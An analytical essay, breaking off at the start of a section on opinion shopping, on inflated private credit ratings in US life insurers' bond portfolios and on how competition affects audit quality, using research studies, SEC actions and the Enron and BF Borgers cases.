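Life insurers' privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12.2% of their bond portfolios, according to *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School. Swedroe summarises the paper in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*. *Market Knows Best* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Drexler and Polacek, gives almost the same total, $478 billion.

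Insurers owned by private equity firms use private ratings most. According to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*, these ratings cover 36% of the portfolio at Blackstone's Everlake and 24% at Apollo's Athene. But Gschossmann and colleagues found that traditional insurers of all sizes also buy them.

S&P, Moody's and Fitch issue about 95% of public ratings. Three smaller agencies supply about 86% of the private ratings that life insurers use: KBRA (the Kroll agency that grew in mortgage bonds after the crisis), DBRS Morningstar and Egan-Jones. The insurer isn't always the paying client. Egan-Jones says investors are its main source of income, while KBRA lists debt issuers and underwriters among those who pay for its ratings.

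Insurers and their owners say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential. This is reasonable, since a private company that borrows from a few insurers may not want competitors to read an agency's analysis of its finances. But confidentiality alone wouldn't make the ratings less accurate.

### Write-downs

Li, Oh and Ricciardi tested whether a private grade means the same as a public one. Insurers must tell regulators how each bond got its grade, so the researchers could compare bonds with the same grade but different kinds of rating. Their data cover 650 life insurers from 2018 to 2025. They used impairments as a sign of trouble. These are write-downs an insurer must record when it no longer considers a credit loss temporary.

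Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely as publicly rated bonds of the same grade to become impaired within a year. The gap was wider among bonds from the same issuer, and it was concentrated below investment grade, where the impairment rate was 4 to 7 percentage points higher for private bonds. Agencies also downgraded privately rated bonds less often, and write-downs on these bonds were larger when they occurred.

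To express this in notches, the researchers measured how much the impairment rate rises with each lower grade among publicly rated bonds. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.4% of public BBB bonds become impaired each year and 0.8% of public bonds three notches lower do. If 0.8% of private BBB bonds become impaired each year, their grade is three notches too high. The actual estimate was 2.5 to 3.3 notches, which would make a private BBB bond about as risky as a public BB-plus or BB.

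Li, Oh and Ricciardi then recalculated the industry's capital with every private rating two notches lower. From 2021 to 2025, insurers would have needed about $4.5 billion more in an average year. Swedroe also reports a five-year total of $22.6 billion, but that sum is misleading because it counts a shortfall that lasts five years five times.

The study has not been peer reviewed. The Royal Gazette also points out that the loss rates were below 1%, in years when few borrowers had trouble repaying. Doubling such a low loss rate needn't threaten an insurer, though a recession would show more clearly how much capital is missing.

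### Defaults and yields

Drexler and Polacek looked at defaults instead of write-downs. They counted each bond once, at its grade when a life insurer first bought it between 2020 and 2024, and treated it as defaulted if an insurer later reported it in the NAIC's lowest category, which corresponds to CC or worse.

| Grade at purchase | Private ratings: defaults and yearly rate | Public ratings: defaults and yearly rate |
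|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 34 (0.43%) | 53 (0.09%) |
| Below investment grade | 30 (0.80%) | 119 (0.87%) |

After controls for the bonds' features and grades, privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default. That is close to the difference in three-year default rates between BBB and BBB-minus bonds, so the paper calls it one notch of inflation. Among the safer half of the bonds, the gap was 1.3 points, which the paper equates with three notches. It calls that half investment grade, but its cutoff is the median rating, BBB-plus, which excludes the two lowest investment grades. The paper reports similar results with the usual cutoff of BBB-minus.

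The three-notch estimate is less reliable than the one-notch estimate. Only 0.88% of investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted, compared with 0.17% of those with public ratings, a raw difference of 0.71 percentage points. The larger figure of 1.3 points depends on the statistical controls and is based on few defaults.

The two studies disagree about which bonds have inflated ratings. Li, Oh and Ricciardi found the strongest effect below investment grade, whereas Drexler and Polacek found none among the riskier half of the bonds. How they measured failure could explain part of the disagreement. A rated bond's NAIC category follows from its rating, so an agency that is slow to downgrade a private bond could also delay the bond's entry into the lowest category. If so, Drexler and Polacek's count would miss some private defaults. Write-downs avoid this problem but depend on the insurer's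 accounting.

Drexler and Polacek also found that insurers' privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade and similar features. That is about the difference in yield between public A-minus and BBB-minus bonds, which are three notches apart. If the whole gap reflected hidden default risk, the private ratings would be about three notches too high.

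But investors also want more interest on a bond that is hard to sell. To measure this, Drexler and Polacek examined the prices at which insurers sold bonds to other investors. Selling a whole issue moved the yield of a privately rated bond by 0.36 points more than that of a publicly rated one. The difference between the original price and the resale price added 0.11 points, though this was not statistically significant, bringing the total for illiquidity to 0.47 points. At the yields in their data, one notch of extra default risk adds about another 0.57 points. Together, illiquidity and default risk account for most of the 1.26 points.

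Some of the illiquidity may come from the private rating, since a buyer who can't see or trust the grade will offer less. Illiquidity is a cost to an insurer that has to sell in a hurry, but it isn't rating inflation, because ratings are supposed to predict default, not how easily a bond can be sold.

Drexler and Polacek found that private ratings predicted extra defaults among bonds with the same grade, but not among bonds with the same yield. The insurers had therefore been paid for the risk they took and didn't need protection from a misleading grade. Their policyholders did, because an insurer's required capital depended on the grade, regardless of the yield.

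### KBRA's reply

KBRA replied to Li, Oh and Ricciardi in *Much Ado About Nothing* (Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt, 2026). KBRA earns money from private ratings, so it has an interest in the dispute, but several of its objections are sound.

- An impairment is an accounting decision. A bond can suffer one without defaulting, and an agency can downgrade a bond that no insurer ever writes down.
- The main test counts a write-down of one dollar the same as a write-down of millions.
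- The researchers inferred the inflation in notches from differences in impairments, and did not observe it directly.
- They then lowered every private rating by two notches, although the strongest evidence comes from bonds below investment grade, which are only about 10% of the privately rated total.
- Data on analysts' education and experience, which the study used to suggest that the smaller agencies have weaker staff, don't show how well those analysts rate bonds.
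- The main data don't identify which agency gave each rating.
- The argument that secrecy causes the inflation depends on a very small number of bonds that have both a private and a public rating.

Together, the two studies somewhat weaken the first and fourth objections. Drexler and Polacek used defaults and still found inflated ratings, and they found them among the safer bonds, where KBRA considers the evidence thin. The second objection is also weaker than it seems, because Li, Oh and Ricciardi looked separately at the size of write-downs and found them larger for privately rated bonds. Still, nobody has measured a uniform two-notch error.

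KBRA's other main argument is that the missing capital is small, at about $4 billion, or 0.5% of the capital that American life insurers hold. By its figures, the industry's capital is 868% of a regulatory benchmark and would be 830% with the extra requirement. That makes a general collapse from this cause unlikely. But the industry average is a poor guide to the risk at an insurer with 36% of its portfolio in privately rated bonds, three times the average share. Regulators set capital requirements firm by firm because policyholders of a weak insurer can't draw on the surplus of a strong one.

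### Payment by investors and the case of Egan-Jones

Egan-Jones has made the fullest public case for the smaller agencies. In a March statement, Egan-Jones (2026) argued that it brings competition to a market that Congress wanted to open up, and that its ratings are paid for mainly by investors, "thereby assuring independence". It added that its larger rivals had enabled the financial crisis and had recently failed to foresee the collapse of two borrowers, Tricolor and First Brands.

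An agency paid by investors is independent of the issuer, and when S&P still charged investors in the 1970s, it was stricter than Moody's. Those investors wanted to know which bonds would default. A life insurer wants to know that too, but it can make its own assessment, and Drexler and Polacek's results on yields suggest that insurers do. But an insurer can't produce a grade that regulators will accept, and for that purpose a generous rating is more useful to it than an accurate one, just as it is to an issuer. Investors who pay for ratings can therefore corrupt them, as issuers can, if they want generous grades more than accurate ones.

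The American SEC forbids a rating agency to rate bonds at the request of any client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year, because such a client could exert too much influence. Late in 2025 Egan-Jones asked for an exemption. An insurance company wanted an unusually large number of ratings before the end of the year, which would have pushed its share of the agency's revenue over the limit. In March the SEC (2026) refused, explaining that private ratings could make undue influence more likely because market participants can't see and criticise them. It also noted that in 2022 it had found that Egan-Jones wilfully violated the same rule, a finding the firm neither admitted nor denied.

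The SEC had been more accommodating to KBRA and Morningstar when they were expanding in commercial mortgage bonds. To encourage competition, it exempted both from the limit and extended the exemptions twice. But those ratings were public, and issuers usually bought more than one for each deal. The exemptions also show why it is difficult to rely on new agencies for independence, because a client that would barely matter to Moody's can provide a tenth of a small agency's income.

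On the same day, the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026) opened a review of whether Egan-Jones could again act as a recognised rater of asset-backed and government securities. The SEC had revoked those two registrations in 2013. Citing findings from its earlier inspections, the SEC now questioned whether the firm had the money and management "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". Sean Egan, the chief executive, defended the firm's resources in a letter, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026).

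The SEC turned the application down on 12 August 2026. Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to be able to address the SEC's concerns. It kept its registrations for companies, financial institutions and insurers, and the NAIC still recognises it, so insurers can still use its private ratings of corporate bonds to set their capital. *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the firm announced on 7 October that it had hired a former branch chief from the SEC's ratings office as its senior director of ratings.

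### Rivalry, secrecy and capital rules

Insurers want high grades because of capital rules. But a private A-minus and a public A-minus require the same capital, so the rules alone can't explain why private ratings are more generous than public ones.

Gschossmann and colleagues, and separately Drexler and Polacek, used the 2021 reform to test how much capital rules mattered. Each team calculated how much the new factors would raise the capital requirement on the bonds an insurer already held. The insurers facing the largest increases turned most to private ratings, which wouldn't be expected if insurers used these ratings only for confidentiality.

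Among large insurers, the effect was already visible in 2018, soon after the NAIC disclosed the planned factors, and it peaked in 2021. Drexler and Polacek estimate that in 2021 an extra percentage point of capital charges was associated with about 11 percentage points more of an insurer's assets in privately rated bonds. No insurer's charges rose by nearly that much. They rose by 0.17 points for the least affected tenth of large insurers and 0.37 points for the most affected tenth, a difference that implies about 2 percentage points more of assets in privately rated bonds.

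The reform caused only part of the growth. Gschossmann and colleagues attribute to it $33 billion of extra demand for privately placed, privately rated debt by the end of 2024, about 8% of all the privately rated bonds that life insurers held. Drexler and Polacek found that the effect had disappeared by 2025, although total holdings were still growing. These figures measure the effect of only one change in the capital rules. The rules as a whole probably had a larger effect, because insurers wanted to save capital before the reform too.

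Secrecy makes inflation harder to detect, which lowers the chance of a bad verdict coming to light in the reputation calculation at the start. Li, Oh and Ricciardi have suggestive evidence that this matters. When one insurer reported a private rating for a bond and another reported a public one, the private rating was as accurate as the public one. But in any year only 1.7% to 3.4% of privately rated bonds also had a public rating, and issuers with nothing to hide may be more willing to get both.

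To hold the issuer constant, Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter. The privately rated bonds had risk factors 1.9 percentage points lower on average, which is more than the gap between A-minus and BBB-minus under the old categories. They also found that a bond's risk factor fell when it changed from a public rating to a private one. The reform pushed insurers towards bonds with private ratings, even publicly issued ones, and had no comparable effect on private placements with public ratings. Insurers were evidently attracted by the private ratings, and not just by the higher yield on bonds that are hard to sell.

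Insurers may also shop among kinds of rating. An NAIC office assesses bonds that lack an acceptable rating. Li, Oh and Ricciardi found that when a bond moved from that office's assessment to a private rating, its grade rose more than four times as often as it fell. When a bond moved to a public rating, its grade rose about as often as it fell. Insurers seem to choose a private rating when it improves the grade, and they could do this even if each private agency were honest.

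The separate effect of rivalry among agencies is the hardest to establish. An insurer can shop for grades only if it has several recognised agencies to choose from, and Drexler and Polacek conclude that the private raters competed aggressively by offering better grades. But they don't test this by comparing agencies or their market shares, and nobody has published a study of private ratings like Becker and Milbourn's study of Fitch.

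The closest thing to such a comparison is a 2024 NAIC study, which compared private ratings with the assessments of the NAIC's own office. Smaller agencies rated about three notches higher than the office and larger agencies about two, according to a press account in a document from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. On the simplest reading, the smaller agencies rated only about one notch higher than the larger, established ones.

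That reading could be wrong in either direction. The NAIC's office is also stricter than the agencies that publish their ratings, so some of the two-notch difference may reflect its own caution. Insurers may have taken their more doubtful bonds to the smaller agencies, which would make those agencies look too lenient. But the larger agencies may have relaxed their private ratings to compete with the smaller ones, in which case rivalry explains some of the two-notch difference too. The NAIC withdrew the study in May 2025 while the agencies were arguing over it. Kroll accused Fitch, which had criticised private ratings, of trying to increase its market share.

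The evidence is therefore stronger for secrecy and capital rules as causes of generous grades than for rivalry. If there were only one recognised agency, insurers would still want generous private grades but couldn't get them from another agency. An agency that had rivals but published its grades would at least have to defend a generous one to people who didn't pay for it.

### The regulators' response

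The NAIC has gradually required insurers to tell it more about their private ratings. They had to supply proof of the ratings with their accounts for 2019. Since 2022 they have also had to submit a report explaining the agency's reasoning, and since 2024 a bond without such a report gets a capital factor of 23.8%, as if it were rated CCC.

From 1 January 2026, the NAIC's staff and state regulators can contest a rating they don't consider a reasonable assessment of the risk. They may compare the bond with similar ones rated by other agencies, make their own assessment, or check whether its yield is unusual for its grade. Drexler and Polacek found that yields predicted defaults better than private grades did, which supports using them. But a regulator who treated all of a bond's extra yield as default risk would penalise bonds that pay more only because they are hard to sell.

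The studies disagree on whether disclosure to regulators helps. Drexler and Polacek think the requirement to submit the agencies' reasoning and the new power to contest ratings may explain why the reform's effect had faded by 2025. Gschossmann and colleagues, whose data end in 2024, found the effect still growing. Li, Oh and Ricciardi report that private ratings became no more accurate when insurers began giving regulators more precise grades in 2020. They also doubt that the NAIC's office can check enough bonds. Its workload of privately rated securities has grown more than tenfold since 2018 while the number of analysts has barely increased, and the number of securities it fails to finish by year-end has risen from about 800 to over 2,000.

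In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that inflated ratings on insurers' private loans could add to the risk of fire sales in a downturn (Harris and Healy, 2025, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*). The US Treasury has announced that it will consult insurance regulators about private ratings.

The NAIC has extended its scrutiny to the ratings on data-centre debt, another fast-growing investment for insurers (Lucas, 2026, *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*). In September 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the NAIC whether state supervision could keep up with the role of private credit firms in life insurance (Sellers, 2026, *Warren presses insurance regulators for answers on private credit ties*).

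ICLE, an American think-tank, warns that excessive capital requirements could make insurance and borrowing more expensive without making insurers safer. If Drexler and Polacek are right that private ratings are inflated by about one notch on average, lowering all of them by two or three would make insurers hold too much capital against many sound bonds. S&P is more selective when it rates an insurer. It makes its own assessment of bonds in the portfolio if it doubts another agency's grades, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025). An insurer that wants a good rating from S&P then gains less from other agencies' generous grades, though its legal capital requirement stays the same.

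## Audit firms competing for clients

For most of the twentieth century, American accountants limited competition through their own code of ethics. According to the Journal of Accountancy, their professional institute banned most advertising in the early 1920s, and its code also came to forbid members to bid against each other. The rule, as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1972), described competitive bidding as "a form of solicitation" and "not in the public interest". A company could still change its auditor, but it couldn't ask several firms for a price.

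In June 1972 the Department of Justice sued the institute, accusing it of eliminating price competition among its roughly 74,000 members (Department of Justice, 1972). The institute settled the same day, and five weeks later the court declared the rule void without a trial. The department wanted to protect the customers who bought accounting services, and its announcement contains nothing about the investors who rely on audits. The advertising ban ended later in the decade, after the Supreme Court ruled in 1977 that Arizona could not stop lawyers from advertising. Marcus (1980), in *What We've Learned Since Accounting Marketing Was Legalized*, expected the change to "reverberate throughout the accounting profession for years to come".

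Fees soon came under pressure. *The Relative Importance of Auditing to the Accounting Profession* (Walker and Doll, 1988), written from within Price Waterhouse, one of the eight firms that then dominated the audits of large companies, describes firms fixing fees for three to five years, offering free consulting time, and sometimes bidding less than half their standard rates. The number of listed companies that changed auditors rose from 194 in 1978 to 719 in 1987. About a third of those that switched in the mid-1980s gave fees as a reason. Between 1983 and 1987, accounting and auditing fell from 63% to 56% of the eight firms' revenue, while management consulting rose from 15% to 20%.

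Auditing was still a good business. The eight firms' audit revenue grew by between 9% and 14% a year, well ahead of inflation, and their audit revenue per audit partner rose by 38% over the period. Consulting grew even faster. Walker and Doll also attribute part of the pressure on fees to a weak economy around 1980 and to mergers among clients, neither of which was related to the code.

Historians disagree about how much the government's action changed the profession. Zeff (2003), in *How the U.S. Accounting Profession Got Where It Is Today*, counts that action among the defining events. Doron, in *Could Accounting Have Saved itself from the Antitrust Laws?*, notes that people often blame the antitrust investigations for leading firms to put growth before audit quality. He found that officials understood auditing poorly and that the institute was reluctant to argue its case.

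Arthur Wyatt, a former Andersen partner, mainly blames consulting. In *Accounting professionalism* (2004), he recalls that Andersen once resigned from all its savings-and-loan clients because it disagreed with an accounting rule they were allowed to use. Its audit revenue then grew relatively quickly, because most clients wanted an auditor who would keep them out of trouble. Wyatt writes that by the 1990s, firms judged audit partners partly on how much consulting they sold to their clients, and that partners too often let a doubtful item pass on the understanding that the client would fix it the next year.

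Consulting was already growing before accountants could bid against each other. Andersen helped install a punched-card system for General Electric in the early 1950s and was recruiting specialists for such work by the early 1960s. So the end of the bans can't have started the move into consulting, though cheaper audits gave firms another reason to make it.

### Why a firm bids below cost

In two 1981 papers, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained why an audit firm might bid below cost and what it then stands to lose by disagreeing with the client.

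1. A new auditor has to learn the client's business, so the first audit costs more than later ones. The client also spends time and money on changing firms.
2. The existing auditor can therefore charge more than a repeat audit costs, up to the point where changing firms would be cheaper for the client.
3. Rival bidders foresee these profits and compete for them by cutting the first year's fee. The winner makes a loss at first and recovers it later.
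4. The auditor loses the remaining profits if the client dismisses it, which gives it a reason to accept a misstatement that the client wants to keep.
5. If outsiders discover the misstatement, other clients may leave too. A firm with more clients has more to lose in this way.

Suppose a repeat audit costs $1 million, a first audit costs $350,000 more (K), and the client would spend $200,000 on changing firms (S). The interest rate r is 10%. If all bidders have the same costs and bid away any excess profit, the existing auditor earns this much in each later year:

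r × (K + S) / (1 + r) = 0.1 × $550,000 / 1.1 = $50,000

| Year | Cost of the audit | Fee | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,350,000 | $850,000 | −$500,000 |
| Each later year | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | $50,000 |

A profit of $50,000 a year is worth $500,000 at the time of the first audit, which equals the firm's loss on that audit. The client has no reason to leave, because a new firm's $850,000 fee plus the $200,000 cost of switching equals what the client already pays.

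DeAngelo argued that the threat to auditors' independence came from the profits they expected in later years, and that these discounts, which critics blamed, were only a result of those profits. By the time an auditor finds a doubtful item, it can't recover the first year's loss, but it can still lose the later profits. Those profits come from start-up and switching costs and would exist without a discount, so a ban on low bids would let the winning firm keep them without having paid for them.

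More bidders don't increase the later profits in this model either, but they could still weaken independence by making it easier for a client to leave. Under the old code, a finance director who disliked the auditor's judgement had no simple way to find a cheaper replacement, so a threat to leave was less credible.

The fifth step explains why a large firm might be stricter. Suppose each of a firm's other clients is worth the same $500,000 in future profits, a concession has a 20% chance of coming to light, and 5% of the other clients will leave if it does. Conceding to keep one $500,000 client is then profitable for a firm with 20 other clients, which expects to lose $100,000, but not for a firm with 200, which expects to lose $1 million. This assumes that the firm decides as a whole. The partner who signs the opinion may depend on one client for most of his income, however many clients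 his colleagues have.

### Andersen and Enron

Before Enron failed, the large firms defended their consulting work by pointing to the reputations they stood to lose. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms* reports that Philip Laskawy, then head of Ernst & Young, said partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee because the "reputation of their firm is too important". But a lawyer for the SEC's chairman told CFO magazine that the partner who approved the audit also marketed the consulting services, and that this affected the partner's pay. In June 2000, after failing to persuade all five remaining large firms to give up consulting, the SEC proposed tighter rules on what auditors could sell, according to the Cato Institute.

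For 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. The total was roughly 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. By DeAngelo's reasoning about size, Andersen should have been willing to risk losing Enron rather than approve bad accounts. But the $52 million was a much larger share of business for the Houston partners who ran the Enron account.

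Andersen's internal messages, which Congress later released, show that the firm knew about the risk. In February 2001 a group of its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, thought its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped one of its own accounting specialists, who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from advising on the audit. This is good evidence of catering, since Enron used its influence to remove a critic.

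The Enron case is much weaker evidence about competition. Andersen had audited Enron since the company was formed in 1985, and no rival's bid is known to have prompted Andersen's decisions in 2001. Enron would have needed only one other suitable firm to threaten to leave. Mergers had also reduced the number of large audit firms from eight to five by then, so competition had fallen since the 1980s if it is measured by the number of rivals. More than half of Andersen's fees from Enron were for non-audit work, which Enron could have taken away even without another auditor to turn to.

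People study Enron because it failed. Testing whether high fees or aggressive rivals cause bad audits also requires counting the companies with similar auditors and fees whose accounts were sound. David Larcker of the Wharton business school did this for consulting fees, using more than 5,000 yearly observations of companies. He told Knowledge at Wharton that it was "not exactly clear" that audit firms doing a lot of consulting were doing bad audits (*Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners*).

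Andersen collapsed partly because of criminal prosecution, not only because it lost its reputation. The Justice Department indicted the firm in March 2002 for destroying Enron documents, and a jury convicted it in June. The conviction ended its right to audit listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm's clients and staff had left.

### A different buyer

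Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management generally proposed the auditor and the company's directors confirmed the choice, according to Walker and Doll. The act requires a committee of directors independent of management to appoint a listed company's auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. This may change the effect of competition, because an executive whose bonus depends on reported profits may prefer a lenient firm, while a director who fears being sued over false accounts has a reason to look for a strict one.

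The act also forbade auditors to sell their audit clients several other services:

- bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems
- valuations and actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management, recruitment, investment and legal services

Auditors can still give tax advice if the committee approves it in advance. The partner in charge must hand over to another partner after five years, which limits how much one person can gain from keeping a client happy. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish violations. Before that, the profession had largely supervised itself.

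These rules removed a large part of what an auditor could gain from pleasing a client. Accounting Today's *Profit vs. audit integrity* describes how firms had increasingly discounted audits to win more profitable consulting work from the same companies. But auditors can still earn the profits from repeat audits that DeAngelo described, and the Project On Government Oversight's *Accounting's Big Lie* objects that audit firms still depend on the companies that choose and pay them. The directors on the committee also represent the present shareholders, who can gain from flattering accounts if they sell before the accounts are corrected. Banks that lend to the company and people who later buy its shares have no vote on the auditor.

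The same rules can leave a company with little choice of auditor. In 2004, an accounting professor told CFO magazine about a large corporation that wanted to replace its auditor, one of the four large firms left after Andersen's collapse (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers). One of the other three already did the corporation's consulting, and the chairman disliked a partner at another, so the corporation invited only the remaining firm to bid.

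Having so few firms makes it harder for clients to bully an auditor by threatening to leave, but it also makes the threat of severe punishment less credible. GAO's *Accounting Firm Consolidation* (2003) reports that the four firms audited more than 78% of American listed companies, so destroying another would have left thousands of them to choose among three. In 2005 the Justice Department settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters for $456 million instead of prosecuting the firm. Limited competition was evidently not enough to keep KPMG or Ernst & Young honest. According to the Harvard ALI Social Impact Review's *Accounting Ethics, Professional Identity, and the Public Interest*, the SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for using stolen information about coming PCAOB inspections and because staff had cheated in internal exams, and Ernst & Young $100 million in 2022 over cheating in ethics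 exams.

### Comparing cities

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of competition by comparing cities. Most use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the firms' squared market shares.

| Audit firms' shares of a city's market | Index |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 75%, 25% | 0.63 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% each for four firms | 0.25 |

A high index means a concentrated market, which researchers usually treat as one with little competition.

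They also need a measure of audit quality, since nobody outside the firm can observe the audit. One measure is how often companies have to restate audited accounts, and another is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash, such as sales on credit. They are abnormal when they are far from what a statistical model predicts for that kind of company. In that case, managers may have manipulated the profit figure and the auditor may have let them.

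Kallapur, Sankaraguruswamy and Zang found in 2010 that abnormal accruals were larger where auditors faced more competition. Newton, Wang and Wilkins found in 2013 that companies in American cities with more auditor competition restated their accounts more often. This suggests that clients can more easily find a lenient auditor when they have more firms to choose from. Later studies of internal-control opinions tested this idea more directly.

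But Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012) found the opposite for accruals in American cities from 2003 to 2009. Auditors tolerated more manipulation where the market was more concentrated. Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013) compared 42 countries and distinguished two kinds of concentration. The four large firms' clients reported more reliable earnings where those firms together had more of the market, but less reliable earnings where one or two of the four dominated the others. Whether the audit market is "too concentrated" could therefore depend on which kind is meant. Eshleman and Lawson (2017) found that concentration went with higher fees and smaller first-year discounts, as one would expect if firms were bidding less aggressively.

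Ho (2019), in *Competition in the Market for Assurance Services*, proposes that both sides are right, depending on how many audit firms a city has. A lone auditor has little reason to work hard because its clients can't go elsewhere. With too many rivals, firms lose the rents that Klein and Leffler thought necessary to maintain quality, and they turn to selling other services. Ho draws the second argument from studies of banks, which took fewer risks when regulation made a banking licence scarce and valuable.

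Ho tested the idea on American metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2014, with almost 117,000 yearly observations of companies. The analysis allows the effect of competition to change direction. Audit quality, whether measured by accruals or restatements, peaked at an index between about 0.56 and 0.63. More competition went with better audits in the more concentrated half of the sample and worse audits in the less concentrated half. Ho also reports that auditors in competitive cities sold more non-audit services, and that these services harmed audit quality more there than elsewhere.

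A peak near 0.6 is surprisingly high, equivalent to two firms holding about 70% and 30% of the market. If the four large firms shared a city equally, it would be well within the range where competition does harm. Only about 6% of the metropolitan areas were within the best range in 2014.

However, the index may not measure rivalry. Ho calculates each auditor's share from its clients' revenue, so a city where one company earns 75% of all revenue has an index of at least 0.56, even if four firms are bidding hard for that company's audit. Cities near the peak may also have a different mix of companies from those at either end, and Ho's controls can remove only the differences that accounting data capture.

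Ho's results on new entrants have a similar problem. Average quality tended to rise when one of the four large firms entered a city and fall when a firm outside the largest seven did. If small newcomers do worse audits, the average falls even when every existing auditor is as careful as before. Ho also found that quality improved in very competitive cities that became less competitive after PCAOB inspections began. But inspections may have improved audits there directly, or driven out the worst firms, without changing how the other firms responded to competition.

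The curve may not reconcile the earlier studies either. Kallapur and colleagues and Boone and colleagues both used abnormal accruals in American cities in the early 2000s, so their samples shouldn't be on opposite sides of the peak. Differences in method are at least as likely to explain the conflicting results.

### Watching the rival firms prepare their bids

Hallman, Kartapanis and Schmidt (2019), in *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market*, observed competition for individual clients. A firm preparing a bid reads the company's past accounts, usually on the SEC's public website, which recorded part of each visitor's internet address. The large audit firms own long blocks of these addresses, so the researchers could see when, for example, Deloitte read the accounts of a KPMG client.

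Hallman and colleagues first checked that these visits were connected with bids. In the three months before a company announced a new auditor, visits by the other large firms tripled. After the announcement, visits by the losing bidders fell back to normal while the winner's stayed high. The researchers could therefore also identify companies that had probably received rival bids but kept their auditor, which a list of auditor changes would miss.

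When rivals showed more interest, the existing auditor's work was more reliable, as measured by whether the company later had to restate its accounts. The auditor's fee also rose less the following year. We would expect the opposite if auditors responded to rivals by giving clients what they wanted. Nearly all the data come from after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the result fits the idea that competition improves audits when an independent committee chooses the auditor.

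The finding also raises doubts about the city studies. Hallman and colleagues saw less bidding where one or two firms dominated an industry, but not where one or two dominated a city. A Houston oil company can hire a team from Dallas, and it may care more about whether the team knows the oil business than about where it is based. If so, concentration in a city is a poor measure of how much competition the auditors there face.

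Selection could explain at least part of the improvement, though. Audit firms want clients that are unlikely to embarrass them, so they may read the accounts of well-run companies more often. A careful audit committee may also invite bids more often and insist on better audits. The study covers only competition among the four large firms, each of which has hundreds of other clients to lose.

Restatements are an awkward measure in all of these studies because they occur only when a company makes an error and someone finds it. If competition leads companies to change auditors more often, and new auditors discover their predecessors' mistakes, more competition will produce more restatements even if no audit has become worse. This could explain part of what Newton and colleagues found. An auditor that keeps a client and overlooks its own past mistakes would also appear more reliable than it is.

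On balance, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that competition makes audits less honest. Results from the study with the best measure of competition favour competition, but only among large audit firms whose clients' directors have reason to care about quality. Competition may affect small firms with small clients differently.

### BF Borgers and the state of oversight

In May 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a Colorado firm that audited hundreds of mostly small listed companies, including Donald Trump's media company. The SEC found that the firm had failed to meet auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. These failures affected at least three-quarters of the filings that relied on the firm's audits and reviews. Staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never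 took place. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from auditing listed companies.

The BF Borgers case shows how badly reputation can fail to keep auditors honest at the bottom of the market. By DeAngelo's reasoning, a firm with so many clients had a lot to lose. But a small company needs an auditor's signature to stay listed, and if its investors don't distinguish between little-known auditors, it has no reason to pay for a better audit. An auditor can then profit from skipping the work altogether. The SEC accused BF Borgers of deceiving its clients as well as investors, whereas Andersen catered to its clients. It isn't clear from the case whether pressure from cheaper rivals played any part. Hundreds of companies had to find new auditors at short notice.

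Investors in such companies depend heavily on inspections because reputation protects them so little. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its future became uncertain in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the SEC's request.

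The board then postponed a new standard for audit firms' internal quality control by a year, to December 2026. The SEC approved a 2026 budget for the board about 9% smaller than the previous year's, and in January 2026 it appointed a new chairman and three other new board members. Large audit firms had complained that the board's demands were excessive, and a smaller budget doesn't necessarily make inspections worse. But if inspections become rarer or milder, the chance of discovering a bad audit will fall most for companies like those that hired BF Borgers, because few others examine their accounts closely.

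## Companies shopping for a clean audit opinion

Restatements and abnormal accruals are indirect signs of a bad audit. Some researchers have studied the audit opinions themselves, asking whether companies keep or replace their auditors to get a favourable opinion.

Companies most want to avoid a going-concern warning (that they may not survive the coming year) and an adverse opinion on internal controls. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, notes that share prices tend to fall and raising money becomes harder after unfavourable opinions. ECGI's *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* adds that executives suffer too.

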